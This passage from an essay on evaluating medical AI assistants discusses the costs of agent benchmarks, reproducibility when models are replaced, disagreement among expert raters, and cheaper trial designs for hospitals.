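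Spending more on an agent evaluation doesn't reliably produce a better score. Hugging Face reports that on a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, which multiply the cost, so the figures a clinic most needs are also the most expensive. If only AI developers can afford them, the public will have to rely on companies' tests of their own products.

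In the Kenyan trial, the model cost about four cents per patient. Most of the work went into tasks that benchmarks don't require, such as getting patients' consent, following them up and watching for harm. Besides paying participants, the Oxford study required other resources, including the time of seven doctors. The researchers also paid 98 participants who had to be replaced because the chatbots failed to reply.

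### Results for models that have been replaced

The Oxford researchers finished collecting data on 14 October 2024, and the journal published the study nearly 16 months later, on 9 February 2026. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025. The journal received the paper in December and accepted it the following June. Some of this time goes into analysis and peer review, which can catch mistakes. Preprints are quicker. Korom and colleagues posted theirs about three months after their study ended.

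New models arrive faster than that. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, and by September the firm was reporting results for the model's successor.

Whether an old result still applies depends on what caused it. Some of Penda's clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and a better model wouldn't change that. Mistakes caused by a gap in the model's medical knowledge are the most likely to have disappeared. The Oxford participants' habit of leaving out symptoms is between these two cases, because a newer chatbot may ask for what is missing.

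Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance because newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, though they add that it is unclear whether higher scores will help real users. The term also seems too strong for the results with users, because a new version can get worse in ways that benchmarks miss, as the models trained to sound warmer did. Good results for an old model therefore need rechecking on the new version as much as bad results do.

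A hospital that wants to apply a trial result to a new model could start by running both models on its stored cases. Suppose they give the same advice in 99% of cases and identical advice has identical effects. Their failure rates then differ by at most one percentage point, but if the old rate was 2%, the new one could still be 3%, a 50% increase. The hospital would have to review the cases where the advice differs, and it would still need a small supervised trial to see whether patients respond differently to the new model's questions.

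### Repeating a calculation and repeating a finding

Researchers can repeat an evaluation by rerunning the same calculation on the same inputs to see whether they get the same number, or by studying new patients in a new place to see whether they reach the same conclusion.

Static benchmarks are best suited to exact reruns, but these also repeat any mistake in the test. For example, an agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks on every run.

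The audits of Epic's first sepsis model are a good example of repeating a finding. Different hospitals got different figures, but all were below the range Epic had reported. This agreement was more useful to a hospital about to buy the model than an exact rerun of the Michigan calculation would have been.

Even a rerun of a static test can give a different score if the settings change. Claude Fable 5.1 has five settings for how much effort it puts into an answer. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), its index score ranged from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, and the amount of text it generated rose elevenfold. Reproducing one of these scores also requires the same prompts, degree of randomness, rule for retrying failed requests and grading models. Artificial Analysis publishes most of these details, but outsiders can't rerun the tests that use private tasks.

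The model itself may also have changed. The Princeton team found that some hosting companies switch to another version of a model without changing its name or telling users. Rabanser and colleagues found that even an unchanged model can give different results from run to run. A published score is therefore much easier to check if it comes with the exact model version, the settings, the date and the results of several runs.

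Trials in clinics are harder to rerun because patient records are private. Agweyu and colleagues can't publish full records, but they plan to release anonymised notes, the AI's advice, patient outcomes and their analysis code within a year of publication. Other researchers could then recalculate the trial's results. The complete instructions given to GPT-4o are already public.

Penda and its software supplier offer a copy of the system for testing at a set-up fee of $700 plus up to $500 a month, so a year could cost $6,700. But the copy depends on GPT-4o, which only OpenAI can provide. If OpenAI withdraws that version, nobody will be able to rerun the system exactly.

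Another clinic couldn't repeat the trial exactly, because AI Consult follows Kenyan treatment guidelines and works inside Penda's record software. A clinic in Brazil, for example, would have to change both, so it would be testing a somewhat different system. If that system also improved the notes, that would be evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on Penda's way of working.

### Graders who disagree

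Many realistic evaluations need experts to judge the results, and experts often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated language models' answers to mental-health questions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, but it ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295 across the aspects of an answer that the psychiatrists rated.

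The lowest figure was for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which are important for safety. If the hospital replaced one psychiatrist with another, the same answer could easily go from acceptable to unacceptable.

Averaging over more raters helps. If a single rater has an ICC of $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of about

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269, so it would take 11 of them to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 42 for boundaries and disclaimers. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern with 15 counselling experts. Single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.03 to 0.26, while estimates for the average of all 15 ranged from 0.30 to 0.84.

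A stable average can still be wrong. The psychiatrists disagreed partly because they followed different schools of clinical thought, so a large panel's average would depend on how many members of each school it included.

Raters can reach high agreement. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters used a scale with defined stages to judge how far models had recognised that a user was delusional. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.82. They disagreed about single days but mostly agreed about when a model's behaviour had changed. A hospital could similarly ask its graders a specific question, such as whether the assistant told the patient to call an ambulance, instead of asking them to rate the reply's safety from one to five.

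An ICC can also be low because the answers are all about equally good, which leaves few real differences for raters to agree on. In the study of delusions, a related measure of agreement was negative for four models whose behaviour hardly changed, even though the raters agreed most on these models. This effect may explain a little of why the psychiatrists' figures were low, so a report should also state how often raters gave the same rating.

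Language models are cheaper graders than people, but they don't solve the problem of inconsistent grades. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four models graded the same conversations, and their agreement on the level of safety and relevance was only 0.12 to 0.28.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share among all such papers may differ. Some of the papers used a fixed computer check, which needs no second rater.

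### Cheaper designs

The simplest way to save money is to use fewer items. Hugging Face cites a study that cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated models' scores to within about 2%. "Small-bench" did much the same for BIG-bench.

Agent tests cannot be shortened as much. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In the hardest comparison, with agents on unfamiliar scaffolds, the best way of choosing tasks still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but it predicted their actual scores much less accurately.

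A short test like this is good enough for making a shortlist, but 100 cases without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 3%. Ndzomga's method also discards tasks that nearly every agent passes, which are the kind that an assistant would fail if it occasionally missed an obvious heart attack.

Simulated users cost less than real ones, but they can behave differently, as they did in the Oxford study, so someone has to check them. Caban describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-bench's shop tasks with both simulated customers and real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American English than of standard American English.

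A hospital can check simulated people against real ones by giving the same cases to the simulation and to a few hundred real people. If the two sets of results have a correlation of $\rho$, the hospital can combine them and get the same precision with about $1-\rho^2$ times as many real people. It would need only 19% as many at a correlation of 0.9, but 91% at a correlation of 0.3, in which case the simulation would hardly be worth building.

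With a silent trial, the hospital could cheaply collect 30,000 real cases in about seven months. Most of the cost is in judging the advice. To reduce it, doctors could review only the cases where the assistant and the nurse disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. If the two disagree in 5% of cases, doctors would review 1,500 cases plus the sample. The sample is needed because the assistant and the nurse may agree and both be wrong. If doctors found no errors in a sample of 1,000 cases, that would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate among all cases where the two agree.

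Hospitals can also share the work. If ten of them used the same assistant and protocol, each could contribute 3,000 cases. Finding no failures in all 30,000 would bound the average failure rate at 1 in 10,000. But each hospital's own cases would bound its own rate at only 1 in 1,000, so a hospital with an unusual mix of patients should be cautious about relying on the average.

Sharing also helps with benchmarks. Princeton University's software cut the time to set up an agent benchmark from up to a week of one person's work to hours. Hugging Face points out in an article that companies, universities and auditors often pay for the same tests because nobody publishes the full results in a reusable form. The article promotes a format its own coalition developed, but the argument is sound.

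The largest saving comes from measuring what clinicians do instead of what happens to patients. In Penda's first study, doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, and the tool reduced them by 13%. The sample-size formula gives about 730 patients per group to detect that reduction, and about 43,000 per group to detect a 13% reduction in treatment failure, which affects only 2% of patients. Neither figure allows for clustering.

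Using a process measure works only if it captures better decisions and those decisions lead to better health. The ratings of written notes in Nigeria may not have captured better decisions. A hospital could reasonably reject an assistant that made nurses' decisions worse in a trial of 1,500 patients. If the decisions improved, the hospital would have a good reason to pay for a larger trial, but it would not yet have evidence that fewer patients came to harm.
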